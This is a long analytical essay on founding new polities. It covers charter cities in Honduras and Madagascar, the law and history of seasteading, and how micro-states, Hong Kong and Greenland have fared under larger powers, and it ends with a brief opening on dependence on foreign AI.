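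Eude's defence shows that indigenous opinion was divided, and the objectors may not all have opposed development. Their complaint was about procedure, and it is a strong one because Honduras has ratified the International Labour Organization's convention on indigenous peoples, which requires governments to consult them about measures that may affect them directly. Laínez reports in *Gobierno y líderes de La Mosquitia acuerdan garantizar la consulta previa* (2026) that in November 2026 the government agreed with leaders from La Mosquitia to consult communities and study the environmental impact before any oil exploration. The agreement does not mention new cities, but a government that has agreed to consult communities about oil would find it awkward to refuse to consult them about a private city.

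Próspera has faced the same complaint from Crawfish Rock. Luisa Connor, who heads the village council, told Foreign Policy in Focus that nobody had consulted the village, and residents learned only in mid-2020 that the project was more than a tourist development. By then the zone was more than two years old. New Land faced the objection before it had built anything.

Romer wanted uninhabited sites so that nobody would have to live under rules they had not chosen. But land that looks empty to a foreign developer often has owners, or farmers and fishers who use it without building on it. Gelephu, Crawfish Rock and La Mosquitia all had people on or beside the site.

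### Madagascar and the missing records

Romer's first attempt to start a charter city ended with a change of government in Madagascar, though later accounts often give the wrong reason. In 2008 and early 2009 he discussed the idea with the country's president, Marc Ravalomanana. According to a profile by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, quoted in Econlib's *Charter Cities* (2010), Romer seemed close to getting two cities. But on 17 March 2009, after weeks of protest and an army mutiny, Ravalomanana lost power to Andry Rajoelina, a former mayor of the capital. Romer did not give the talk that made charter cities famous until that July.

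Ten years later, the Devpolicy Blog's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019) said that the plan had caused violent riots in the places where the cities were to go. The blog published a correction the next day, as the riots had been about a plan to lease farmland to the South Korean company Daewoo. *Countries at the Crossroads 2011* (2011) puts the area at 1.3 million hectares, nearly half of the country's arable land, and lists other grievances, including a presidential aircraft bought with public money. It describes Ravalomanana's closure of Rajoelina's television station in December 2008 as the tipping point.

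Romer gave Canadian parliamentarians his own version of events, in testimony on openparliament.ca. He said that he had had some conversations with the president about a city on a very small piece of land, and that nobody discussed it publicly during the coup. He added that the government had never accepted Daewoo's terms and that the coup's organisers had used the story as a pretext. Romer has an interest in showing that people did not reject his idea, but his account is plausible because protesters could hardly have rioted against a plan they had not heard of.

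So the charter city did not cause the coup, but the plan might still have been unpopular. One day after taking power, Rajoelina cancelled the Daewoo lease, saying that under the constitution Madagascar's land was "neither for sale nor for rent" (Mail & Guardian, *New leader calls off S Korean land deal*, 2009). He would probably have said the same about a city under foreign rules.

Other failures are even harder to trace, because founders hold events and issue press releases when a project begins but rarely announce its end. The fullest account of Morazán comes from an institute that advised it, and its count of residents is from 2024. Companies that give up often do no more than withdraw part of their website, as New Land did.

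The gaps in the record probably distort the list of causes. A coup or court ruling makes the news, so historians can find it later, but a project that runs out of money usually ends without public notice. Lack of money has therefore probably ended more new cities than the record shows, although investors may have stayed away because the founders had no legal powers to offer them.

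## Can a new polity be founded at sea?

Projects on land needed a government's consent, and several lost it after an election or a court ruling. Seasteaders hoped to found a polity (a self-governing community) at sea without needing any government's consent. People have been trying since the 1960s, but navies, police forces or running costs ended most attempts within months. The few that lasted either gave up any claim to independence or were too small for a government to bother with.

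### Homes that can leave

The American engineer Wayne Gramlich proposed settling the ocean in the late 1990s, on platforms that would float on empty plastic drinks bottles. Patri Friedman, a software engineer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, added a political theory in *Dynamic Geography* (2002), which treats government as an industry with too little competition. Reason's *20,000 Nations Above the Sea* traces this idea to a remark by his father, David Friedman, that governments would behave very differently if everyone lived in trailers and could drive away. Gramlich and Patri Friedman founded the Seasteading Institute in 2008 with money from Peter Thiel.

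*Seasteading* (Friedman and Taylor, 2012) gives the fullest account of the theory. Friedman and Taylor argue that bad policies come from bad constitutions, which stay bad because people cannot easily switch governments. More competition would help, but governments would first have to allow it, and they rarely give up power without being forced. They raise the same objection to charter cities. Honduras showed that they were too pessimistic about whether a government would consent, but right to distrust that consent.

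They concluded that activists should work on technology instead, because engineers can improve it without a government's permission. Affordable floating homes would make it easier to start a government, since no state owns the high seas, and easier to leave one, since a family could tow its house elsewhere. Owners would also have a better reason to leave. On land, a tax rise lowers the price of every house it applies to, so an owner loses about as much by selling as by staying. A floating house keeps its value as long as its owner can move it somewhere with lower taxes.

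Their best example is the Bajau Laut, a people of Southeast Asia who lived entirely on boats until the 1950s. Between five and fifty families moored together, and a group that fell out with the others could sail to another mooring. Coastal lords protected them from slave raiders in return for favourable trade. Each lord had to offer decent terms because the Bajau Laut could always move to another lord a little further up the coast. Even with this real competition between governments, they still depended on a lord for protection.

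Friedman and Taylor, citing Lee's *The Problem with Seasteading* (2010), accept that jobs and friends keep people in place far more than furniture does. They therefore expect towable homes to have only a minor effect on competition between governments. They put more hope in businesses, which they think would move more readily and so force governments to treat everyone better. But a government can offer better terms to mobile businesses alone, as special economic zones do.

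The economist Robin Hanson used the trailer comparison to argue against seasteading in Overcoming Bias' *I'm Not Seaing It*. People who want a community that can drive away from bad rules could already form one with trucks and trailer parks, for much less than it costs to live at sea, but hardly anyone does. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a trailer is always in some state's territory and a platform on the high seas would not be. So the argument for going to sea depends on what the law allows there.

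### What the law allows at each distance

The main rules are in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), which came into force in 1994. The United States never joined, but it accepts most of the rules as binding custom. Distances run from the baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast.

The territorial sea extends **up to 12 nautical miles (22 km)** from the coast. The coastal state is sovereign there, as it is on land. Foreign ships may pass through, but they must keep moving, so a settlement needs the state's permission to stay. For another 12 nautical miles, the state can also enforce its customs, tax, immigration and health laws against ships on their way in or out.

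The **exclusive economic zone** extends up to 200 nautical miles (370 km) from the coast. Within it, the coastal state controls the fish, the seabed's resources and any energy from the water and wind. Under Article 60 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, only the coastal state may build or authorise artificial islands there, and it has exclusive jurisdiction over them, including over customs, tax, health, safety and immigration. An artificial island has no territorial sea, so a government cannot extend its borders by building one. The coastal state may set a safety zone around it, normally of at most 500 metres.

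Article 60 leaves a small gap because it covers every artificial island in the exclusive economic zone, but other structures only if they serve an economic purpose or might interfere with the coastal state's rights. A founder could argue that a floating house does neither. Article 59 would then settle the dispute by weighing the interests of everyone involved, and the coastal state, which can enforce its position with a coast guard, would be unlikely to lose. A founder could also call the house a ship, since ships may sail freely through the zone. But a house anchored for years would hardly count as sailing, and a ship must fly a state's flag.

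**The high seas** begin 200 nautical miles from the coast, but a state whose continental shelf extends further also controls artificial islands above the shelf. Article 87 of the treaty (text online from IMOA, a Philippine maritime institute) gives states the freedom to build artificial islands, so a private group can use that freedom only through a state. Even if the group somehow became a state itself, Article 89 would bar it from claiming sovereignty over any part of the high seas.

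The law review article *Artificial Islands and Territory* argues that the convention does not settle whether an artificial island could count as territory. Even if it could, its owners would have no claim to the waters around it, and they would still need other governments to recognise them as a state.

A ship on the high seas is under the exclusive jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies. That state must inspect the ship, make sure the crew is qualified and apply its own law on board. Women on Waves, a Dutch group that Friedman and Taylor count among the forerunners of seasteading, uses this rule to provide abortions under Dutch law outside the waters of countries that ban them. But seastead residents who choose a flag for its laws do not get a vote on those laws.

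Any warship may board a vessel that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. If the suspicion is wrong, the ship's owners can claim compensation, but a settlement that had refused a flag could not, because the suspicion would be correct. It would also have no flag state to protest on its behalf. Governments disagree about what the boarding state may do next. American law puts stateless vessels under American jurisdiction, and courts have convicted drug smugglers on that basis. Flying two flags does not help, since other states may treat such a ship as having none.

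### From Rose Island to the *Satoshi*

In the 1960s many countries claimed a narrower territorial sea, so a platform could stand outside it and still be visible from the beach. The Italian engineer Giorgio Rosa built a platform of 400 square metres about 11 kilometres off Rimini, with a bar and a post office. He declared it the Republic of Rose Island on 1 May 1968, with Esperanto as its official language. Italian forces took it over within eight weeks, and the navy blew it up the following February. The Dutch had taken more legal care in 1964, when parliament passed a law specifically to close a television station on a platform off Noordwijk. Both sites would be inside the territorial sea today.

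Sealand, a wartime fort seven nautical miles off the English coast, is the one survivor from that decade. Roy Bates, a former army major who ran a pirate radio station, occupied the fort and declared it independent in 1967. The next year an English court refused to try him on firearms charges because the fort was outside the territorial sea, then three miles wide. Britain extended its territorial sea to 12 miles in 1987, which put the fort inside it.

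Friedman and Taylor credit Sealand with "a certain degree of international recognition", but no state recognises it. It came closest in 1978, when a German diplomat visited to ask for the release of a German whom the Bates family had captured after an armed takeover of the fort. HavenCo began storing clients' data on the fort in 2000, aiming to put it beyond the reach of any law, but went out of business within a decade. Britain has presumably left Sealand alone because evicting one or two caretakers isn't worth the trouble. A settlement with three hundred residents and a bank would probably get more attention.

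Minerva shows how little force it takes to stop a new country at sea. In 1972 Michael Oliver, a Las Vegas property millionaire, had sand piled onto a reef between Tonga and Fiji that lay about a metre under water at high tide. He planned a country without taxes or welfare. Tonga, with fewer than 100,000 people, annexed the reef that June after its king sailed out with soldiers and a work gang of convicts. A second group landed in 1982, and Tongan troops removed it within weeks.

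By the 2010s the Seasteading Institute had turned from international waters to a host state because both the weather and the law would be easier near a coast, according to the Foundation for Intentional Community's *Are Seasteading Communities the Next Wave of Sustainable Living?* KQED's *Seasteading* (2017) noted that earlier plans for the open sea and for the Californian coast had already failed.

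In January 2017 French Polynesia signed an agreement to study a floating settlement with special rules in one of its lagoons. PM Network's *Making Waves* (2018) reported that the government had let a Singapore-based company, Blue Frontiers, go ahead near Tahiti. But the project still depended on local politics. The agreement was not binding, and many residents disliked the idea of rich foreigners getting a tax haven in their lagoon. As the 2018 election approached, the government said the agreement had lapsed, and Blue Frontiers built nothing.

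A smaller project reached the water the following year. Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, lived for about two months in a cabin on a floating steel column, roughly 14 nautical miles off Phuket. They believed Thai jurisdiction ended at 12 miles, but they were well inside Thailand's exclusive economic zone. In April 2019 the navy accused them of endangering Thailand's sovereignty, a crime punishable by death. They fled, and the navy towed the cabin ashore. The charge was far out of proportion to one small cabin, but Thailand had a strong claim under Article 60 to decide whether it could stay.

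Ocean Builders, the company behind the cabin, moved to Panama. In October 2020 Elwartowski and his partners bought a 245-metre cruise ship for about $9.5 million, renamed it *Satoshi* after the inventor of bitcoin, and planned to anchor it off Panama as a community of cryptocurrency entrepreneurs. Panama insisted on treating it as a ship, so the usual inspections and sewage rules applied. Insurers would not cover it and few people bought cabins. The owners gave up in December, before anybody had moved in, and a British cruise line bought the ship in 2021.

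The company has since concentrated on houses. When a reporter visited for Hakai Magazine's *The Quest for a Floating Utopia*, Elwartowski was planning to make their walls with a 3D printer hung from a beam in his garage. The first model tilted badly at its public launch in 2022. Rüdiger Koch, a German engineer and co-founder, set a world record by spending 120 days in a capsule under one of the houses, ending in January 2025. The houses float in Panama's waters under Panama's laws, which has kept the company out of trouble but leaves the houses with no more autonomy than a house on shore.

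### What it costs to live there

Friedman and Taylor expected space on early seasteads to cost about as much as in a major American city. DeltaSync, a Dutch engineering firm hired by the Seasteading Institute, made a similar estimate in 2014 of about $500 per square foot ($5,400 per square metre) of usable space on concrete platforms 50 metres across. Ocean Builders has advertised houses of some 75 square metres for about $295,000 to $1.5 million, or roughly $4,000 to $20,000 per square metre.

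These prices are for sheltered water. The power that waves carry, in kilowatts per metre of wave front, is approximately

0.5 × *H*² × *T*

where *H* is the wave height in metres and *T* is the time in seconds between one wave and the next. Lagoon waves half a metre high, three seconds apart, carry about 0.4 kilowatts per metre. Ten-metre storm waves, 14 seconds apart, carry about 700. The storm waves are also about 300 metres long, against 14 metres for the lagoon waves. A 50-metre platform spans several lagoon waves at once and barely moves, whereas a storm wave would lift and tilt the whole platform.

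Oil companies handle this with very long ships or floating columns that reach some 150 metres down. A column that deep takes about 25 seconds to bob up and down, which is too slow to resonate with the waves. Both solutions are expensive. The blog Unenumerated (2008) advised Gramlich and Friedman to start with ordinary ships and offshore platforms. These would be cruder than their own designs but cheaper to try, and offshore engineers already knew how to check them.

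Settlers in mid-ocean would also have to import their food, since there are few fish there. The Independent quotes an argument that they would have to import everything, because they would have no energy for desalination, but this is too pessimistic about water. Desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes about four kilowatt-hours, so 150 litres a day for one person takes 0.6 kilowatt-hours, less than many refrigerators use in a day.

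The table estimates the yearly cost per person for 300 people in sheltered water. Only the building cost comes from DeltaSync, and the other costs are assumed round numbers.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost per resident |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms and buildings | 40 square metres each, paid off over 30 years at 8 per cent interest | $19,200 |
| Upkeep and insurance | 4 per cent of the building cost | $8,600 |
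| Power | 1 kilowatt on average, at $0.30 per kilowatt-hour | $2,600 |
| Food and other goods | $500 a month | $6,000 |
| Supply boat | $3,000 a day with crew | $3,700 |
| Staff, including a doctor and guards | 25 people at $50,000 | $4,200 |
| Total | | $44,300 |

The structure accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total. If open-ocean platforms cost twice as much to build and maintain, the total would rise to about $72,000. A software developer with foreign clients could pay the lower total, but the factory workers for whom Mazzone built Ciudad Morazán earned less than $5,000 a year.

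The *Satoshi*, a second-hand ship, would have cost 300 residents about $32,000 each to buy, compared with $216,000 each for the platforms. But a big ship needs much the same crew, fuel and inspections however many people live on it. If those came to $1 million a month, 300 residents would each pay $40,000 a year, while 1,500 would each pay $8,000. A ship can therefore be the cheapest way to live at sea if well over a thousand people agree to move in at about the same time.

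### The projects of 2025 and 2026

The small projects have stayed close to shore. ArkPad, listed in the Seasteading Institute's *Active Projects*, is building a floating house at Boracay in the Philippines and also wants to build floating resorts. According to the Seasteading Institute's *Own a piece of floating real estate*, investors were promised a refund if construction of a resort did not begin by mid-2026. *Atlas Island* describes a group with about 400 online members that wants a floating city-state but plans to start with individual boats in marinas. Marc Collins Chen, who helped arrange the French Polynesian agreement, went on to Oceanix, a company whose first planned district is in the harbour of Busan, South Korea.

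Freedom Ship, at the other extreme, is a proposed nuclear-powered vessel for 80,000 people. The plans include a stadium and eight helipads, according to *Someone Wants to Build a Nuclear-Powered Floating City for 80,000 People* (Fike, 2026). The ship's promoters have been looking for money since the 1990s.

In November 2026 Palmer Luckey, co-founder of the American weapons company Anduril, disclosed a seastead project called SLAB. According to Fox and Lion's *Palmer Luckey reveals SLAB seastead for U.S. industry* (2026), he wants a platform that lasts 1,000 years and hosts industries such as oil refining and medical research. He and some friends funded it in 2017 at a valuation of $1 billion, though he admits it "still has a long way to go".

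Palmer Luckey wrote only of escaping "state/local laws" with SLAB, his planned seastead, although the headline of TechSpot's *Palmer Luckey plans to build a sovereign city at sea* (2026) describes freedom from US laws. Most American states' waters end three nautical miles out, but federal law continues well beyond that. For some structures fixed to the seabed, federal law adopts the rules of the nearest state. Luckey also called SLAB the one seastead designed "to make America stronger", so it would not suit anyone who wants to get away from a dominant AI power.

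Much of the new money is going into machines. Panthalassa, an Oregon company, raised another $250 million in December 2026 at a valuation of nearly $2 billion (Turoczy, 2026, *Portland’s Panthalassa raises $250M more for wave powered data centers*). It is developing floating data centres that run on wave energy and steer themselves, with nobody on board. If they work, they will show that waves can provide plenty of power far from land, which would also help a settlement. But they will also extend American computing power into the open ocean. Reason's *Should data centers go seasteading?* (2026) points out that a technology company's home country can still regulate it when its data centres are offshore.

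### A host's waters or a friendly flag

A founder has two realistic legal options, and both depend on an existing state. The first is to settle in a host state's waters with its permission, as Blue Frontiers tried to do. Such a settlement is a floating special economic zone or charter city, and the host can revoke its privileges in the same way.

The second option is to register as a ship and stay on the high seas under the flag of a state that does little vetting. The three largest ship registries belong to Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Companies in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registries, the Marshall Islands relies on the United States for its defence, and Panama has removed ships that Washington sanctioned. The fourth largest registry belongs to Hong Kong, which is part of China. A founder who wants to be out of reach of both the United States and China would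 do better with a smaller registry, but its government would have less power to protect the ship if an American or Chinese vessel stopped it.

The ability to move still has some value. Próspera's owners could not move their land when Honduras turned against the project, but a floating town could in principle leave. In practice it would need tugs, good weather and platforms strong enough for the voyage, and platforms designed for a lagoon probably would not be strong enough. The Bajau Laut could bargain with one lord because another would take them in, and a floating town would likewise have to find a second host before it fell out with the first.

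## How have very small states stayed independent until now?

Charter cities depend on a host state and ships on a flag state, but Monaco and Liechtenstein are sovereign states with seats at the United Nations. Each has about 40,000 people, fewer than Próspera's founders planned for their first phase. Both border much stronger countries and have given up a good deal to stay independent.

### What counts as a state

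When deciding whether a place is a state, lawyers usually start with the *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), a treaty between countries in the Americas. Under Article 1, a state should have a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. Few countries joined the convention, as the textbook chapter *International Legal Persons* points out, but its list remains the standard test. Vijai Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, considers the test too rigid. Practice does not always follow it. Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations through the 1990s without a working government. Taiwan meets all four criteria, but only about a dozen states recognise it.

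Lawyers disagree about whether recognition creates a state. On the declaratory view, which Article 3 of the Montevideo Convention adopts, a place that meets the criteria is already a state, and other governments merely acknowledge it. On the constitutive view, a place becomes a state only when others recognise it. Kosovo would then be a state for France, which recognises it, but part of Serbia for Russia, which does not. This odd result is one reason most lawyers prefer the declaratory view.

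Meeting the declaratory theory's criteria for statehood did little for Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia in 1991 and has had its own elections, army and currency for decades. No member of the United Nations recognised it until Israel did in December 2025, and during those 34 years it could not borrow from the World Bank.

A charter city fails the fourth criterion for statehood because its host country conducts its foreign relations. Próspera roughly meets the other three, but if it declared independence, other governments would see it as a breakaway region of Honduras.

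A seastead also has trouble meeting the territory and population requirements for statehood. In 1978 a man who had taken Sealand's citizenship asked a court in Cologne to rule that he was no longer German. The court refused, holding that a state's territory must be a natural part of the earth's surface. Sealand was a fort on pillars, and the court also found that the few people there did not form a real community.

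United Nations membership is the most important form of recognition. A new member needs nine of the 15 votes in the Security Council, no veto from a permanent member, and then two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either AI power could keep a new state out. The Soviet Union vetoed Kuwait's application in 1961, when Iraq was claiming the country, and Kuwait did not join until 1963. The League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations, rejected Liechtenstein in 1920, partly because it was tiny, had no army and left its diplomacy to others. Liechtenstein joined the United Nations only in 1990.

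### How states have died

Recognised states have disappeared too. Half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist, as the American political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out in *State Death* (2007). She started from the list of states in the Correlates of War project, a database for the study of wars. For the early decades, that list included only countries to which Britain and France had sent diplomats, so Fazal searched British and French archives for treaties with other polities. She added those that met the project's population threshold of 500,000, as she describes in *State Membership in the International System*.

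In *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal (2022) counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. By her count, a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, or about 43 in total. About a quarter of all states in that period died violently.

Fazal (2004) argues in *State Death in the International System* that countries between two rivals were most at risk of losing their independence. Each rival feared that the other would take the country first, and neither could make a believable promise to leave it alone, so a rival had reason to take it even without wanting the land for its own sake. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided up Poland between 1772 and 1795, and Japan annexed Korea after fighting China and Russia.

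Commercial ties gave little protection. African and Asian countries that had trade deals with Britain or France were more likely to lose their independence than Latin American and Middle Eastern countries that also hosted British or French embassies. Britain signed treaties with Punjab and Sindh but never opened diplomatic missions in either, and it conquered both. Founders of charter cities tend to have many business partners and no ambassadors, so they are closer to Punjab and Sindh than to the countries that hosted embassies.

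The population threshold leaves out the places most like a charter city. In 1815 the European powers made Kraków a neutral free city of about 100,000 people, with few taxes on trade, under the protection of Austria, Prussia and Russia. After an uprising in 1846, Austria annexed it with the consent of the other two protectors, and Britain and France only protested. If Fazal had been able to count such places, the death rate would probably be higher.

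About half the states that have lost their independence by force since 1816 later regained it, and Fazal found that nationalist resistance was an important predictor of which ones did. Poland regained its independence after 123 years. A new city could expect little such resistance, because most residents would have arrived recently and kept another passport, so they would be more likely to leave than to fight.

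Violent state deaths almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes this mostly to a norm against conquest, which governments wrote into the United Nations Charter and the United States chose to enforce because it thought disputes over land caused wars. Nuclear weapons made large wars more dangerous, and growing trade let countries buy resources they might once have conquered. But a foreign power can still take over a government without changing the country's borders. Fazal counts some American occupations, such as those of Afghanistan and Iraq, as violent state deaths, although the United States did not want either country's land.

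### What protectors ask for in return

The norm does not explain how small states manage in ordinary times. Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018), in *The Theory of Shelter*, argue that small states cannot field large armies, staff many embassies or get through a slump on their own, so they seek "shelter" from larger states and international organisations. Political shelter includes military and diplomatic backing. Economic shelter can mean loans, market access or a shared currency. Societal shelter means people and ideas from outside, including places at foreign universities. The protector may want a say over policy or resources in return.

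Baldur Thorhallsson's *Shelter Theory and Iceland* describes what his country got from the United States. The United States kept a base there that accounted for 2–5 per cent of Iceland's output, and it paid for the main international airport. The Americans valued the base, which gave Iceland enough leverage to win a series of fishing disputes with Britain. But the United States closed the base in 2006, and in 2008 it refused to help when Iceland's economy collapsed, although it helped several other countries. Iceland considered a Russian loan and later arranged a currency swap with China.

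Thorhallsson concludes that organisations with binding rules may be more reliable than a single protector. This seems right for Iceland, but no such organisation would admit a new polity that few states recognise. Shelter theory is also partly circular, because Thorhallsson and Steinsson count a relationship as shelter only if the small state gains more from it than it loses. The theory is more useful as a list of questions than as a prediction.

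France protects Monaco, and from 1918 until a new treaty took effect in 2005, Monaco had to act in line with French political, military and economic interests. In 1962, when wealthy French people were moving there to avoid tax, President Charles de Gaulle put customs posts on the border. The next year Monaco agreed to let France tax most of the French citizens who had recently moved in. Monaco stayed independent and remained a tax haven for nearly everyone except French citizens.

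Liechtenstein abolished its army in 1868. It shares a customs area and a currency with Switzerland, and applies a good deal of Swiss law as a result. It has also yielded to pressure from other countries, agreeing to share information with foreign tax authorities after Germany used stolen data from a Liechtenstein bank to pursue tax evaders in 2008.

Singapore is much larger, with about six million people, and relies less on any one protector. It conscripts its young men and spends about 3 per cent of its output on defence. American ships and aircraft have used its bases since 1990, but it is not a formal American ally, and China is its largest trading partner. Staying on good terms with both takes constant effort. In 2016 Hong Kong customs seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from exercises in Taiwan and held them for two months, which many people took as a rebuke from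 Beijing.

Kuwait's protector came only after the state had fallen. Iraq invaded on 2 August 1990, overran the country in two days and annexed it. The Security Council declared the annexation void, and an American-led coalition drove Iraq out by the end of February 1991. By then Kuwait had the United Nations seat that the Soviet Union had once denied it, as well as a large share of the world's oil. Saudi Arabia, which feared being next, let the coalition use its territory. Very few small places could count on all these advantages.

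### Hong Kong's 50 years

Hong Kong had a stronger written promise than any charter city has received. Britain held most of the territory on a lease that ran out in 1997 and agreed to return all of it to China. The two governments signed the Joint Declaration on 19 December 1984 and registered it with the United Nations in June 1985, according to the Hong Kong government's *Joint Declaration*.

China promised Hong Kong "a high degree of autonomy" in everything except foreign affairs and defence. The territory would keep its own laws, currency, customs and finances, and its courts would have the final say in cases. Beijing would not tax it. Residents would keep their freedoms of speech, the press, assembly, travel and religion. China promised not to change these policies for 50 years. The colonial government told residents in *Implementation of the Sino-British Joint Declaration* (Hong Kong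 Year Books, 1995) that a treaty of this kind was "the highest form of commitment between sovereign states".

No one outside China could enforce the Sino-British treaty on Hong Kong. The treaty set up a joint group for consultation, which ended its work in 2000, but named no court to settle disputes, and China does not accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The Basic Law, which put the treaty's promises into effect inside Hong Kong, is a Chinese statute, and the Standing Committee in Beijing has the final authority to interpret it.

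For some years China mostly kept its promise. In 2003 Hong Kong's government withdrew a security bill after about half a million people marched against it. But in 2014 Beijing decided that voters could choose the city's leader only from candidates a committee had approved, and protesters occupied main roads for 79 days. In 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman called the Joint Declaration a historical document that was "not at all binding" on the central government, as quoted in Green Bean Media's *40th anniversary of the Joint Declaration, so what?* His claim seems to conflict with the text, in which both governments agreed to implement the declarations and described the document and its annexes as "equally binding".

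In 2019 a bill to allow extradition from Hong Kong to mainland China set off months of mass protests, some of them violent. Beijing responded with a national security law, which the Standing Committee passed on 30 June 2020 without a vote in Hong Kong's legislature. People convicted of secession, subversion, terrorism or collusion with foreign forces can go to prison for life. The city's leader designates the judges for these cases. A mainland security office operates in the city outside the jurisdiction of its courts, and mainland authorities can take over some prosecutions. In 2021 Beijing reduced the directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 of 70 to 20 of 90 and had officials vet every candidate. Hong Kong courts have since jailed dozens of opposition politicians, and in December 2025 convicted Jimmy Lai, the founder of a popular pro-democracy newspaper.

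Other states could do little. At the United Nations Human Rights Council, 27 countries criticised the law and 53 supported China. The United States ended Hong Kong's special trade treatment and sanctioned officials, including the city's leader. Britain declared China in breach of the treaty and, like several other countries, suspended its extradition agreement with Hong Kong. The most useful help was the visa Britain opened in January 2021 for Hong Kong residents with British overseas nationality and their families, which more than 150,000 people have used to move.

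China broke its promise of 50 years of autonomy for Hong Kong after 23 years. Honduras turned against the ZEDEs eight years after the treaty with Kuwait on which Próspera's 50-year claim rests. Hong Kong's treaty was far stronger on paper, since it covered seven million residents and was signed by two permanent members of the Security Council. But those residents couldn't sue under it, whereas Próspera's investors can sue, though only for money. The balance of power mattered more than the wording of the treaties. Honduras probably left Próspera open partly because closing it might be expensive, while no foreign government was willing to punish China severely enough to stop it.

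Beijing also kept the parts of the arrangement that were useful to it, including the free port, the separate currency and the low taxes. People who had moved to Hong Kong to live outside Communist Party rule lost most of what they had come for, but those who had come to do business lost relatively little.

### Is the norm against conquest weakening?

The norm against conquest never covered Hong Kong, which was legally Chinese. It also didn't protect Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region that governed itself for three decades inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders. Azerbaijan took it in a day in September 2023 while Russian peacekeepers stood by, and more than 100,000 people fled. A charter city that declared independence would be in the same legal position.

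For recognised states, Ukraine is the main test of the norm against conquest. Fazal argued in 2022 that the norm might suffer more lasting damage if other governments accepted a limited seizure of territory than if they rejected a larger one. In a March 2025 essay, excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), she was already describing the norm as "crumbling".

The negotiations since then support her. The United States, which did the most to establish the norm, has offered terms that would weaken it. Under an American plan reported in October, Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO and sanctions on Russia would be eased, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). In November, Ukraine rejected an American proposal to redraw the borders of Donetsk and Luhansk so that Russia could claim to have captured both regions in full, as Meduza's *Ukraine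 rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026) reports. Moscow was demanding about 5,200 square kilometres that its army had failed to take in nearly five years of fighting, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина отвергла предложение Трампа о пересмотре границ Донбасса* (2026).

The United States has also demanded territory. Earlier in 2026, President Trump threatened European allies with tariffs until Greenland came under American control (Sutherland, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, 2026). The signed *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark* and two other governments, dated 22 September, instead reaffirms Danish sovereignty and recognises Greenlanders as a people with a right to self-determination. It also lets the United States expand its existing base, open two more defence areas and propose others. Trump described the result as "permanent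 control over security" (CBS News, *Denmark and Greenland leaders cautiously optimistic after security deal with U.S*, 2026).

Greenland's concessions fit shelter theory, except that much of the danger came from its protector, the United States. *Trump secures Greenland military deal* (Percival, 2026) reports that the agreement has no expiry date and gives Washington a say over sensitive foreign investment. If Greenland becomes independent, it must stay in NATO and take over the existing defence obligations. Greenland's parliament approved the deal by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Danish lawmakers approved it 109–0, according to ABC News' *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US* (2026). A company with plans for the island, as Praxis once had, might now also need Washington's approval.

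Trump's threats have alarmed legal scholars. Hathaway and Shapiro (2025), in *Might Unmakes Right*, see them as a challenge to a prohibition that dates back to 1928. Monica Hakimi, in a Columbia Law School interview (*Professor Monica Hakimi on Territorial Conflict and International Law*), worries most that other states will stop expecting the United States to defend borders. Force without annexation has also become easier to imagine since January 2026, when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York for trial.

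The norm against conquest may always have protected less than people thought. In *Evolution of territorial conquest after 1945*, the political scientist Dan Altman found that seizures of small territories have not declined since 1945. Governments have become more careful to avoid war, so they choose places with few people and no garrison, take them quickly and hope that nobody fights back. His book *Taking Territory*, summarised in the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), extends the argument. Tonga's annexation of the Minerva reef in 1972 fits this pattern, and most seasteads and charter cities would be similar targets.

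Most borders also seem safe. About 80 per cent of pairs of neighbouring countries have either never had a territorial dispute or settled their last one at least 20 years ago, and disputes rarely break out after two quiet decades. Neighbours get used to a settled border and build trade and policing around it. But a new polity would start with a new border, which its host country would probably dispute.

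### What a new polity would need

This history suggests that a new polity would need recognition, a protector, usefulness to more than one power, and some way to deter seizure. The first two are hard to get without the consent of an AI power. Both AI powers can veto membership of the United Nations, and a protector strong enough to hold off one of them would probably be the other or its close ally.

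Being useful to several powers can protect a state or endanger it. Poland mattered to all three of its neighbours, and they divided it among themselves. Singapore is safer because ships of every country can use its port while it stays independent, so no power has to seize it to benefit. A small polity with something that each AI power wanted to keep from the others, such as a very large data centre, would be in a position closer to Poland's.

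To make itself hard to seize, a small state usually needs conscription, as in Singapore, or allies who will fight. Liechtenstein manages without either because an invader would gain little and would anger Switzerland and the rest of Europe. A small town could copy this only if its neighbours cared what happened to it.

Of the current projects, Gelephu comes closest to meeting the conditions, because it is part of Bhutan, which has India's protection and has been a member of the United Nations since 1971. The neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim, which had left its defence and foreign relations to India, never became a member. In 1975 Indian troops disarmed the palace guard, and after a referendum Sikkim became an Indian state.

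## Could a new polity secure itself and run on AI it does not control?

A new polity would have to import its AI, much as Monaco uses the euro and Liechtenstein the Swiss franc without difficulty. Depending on foreign AI is more dangerous than depending on a foreign currency, because a country that turned hostile could shut off a model on its servers the same day, while banknotes already in circulation would keep their value. A small city could afford to run a good open-weight model on its own machines, but it could not make the chips or train a frontier model, and it would usually learn about the most serious security flaws after the dominant AI powers did.

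### Who holds the compute

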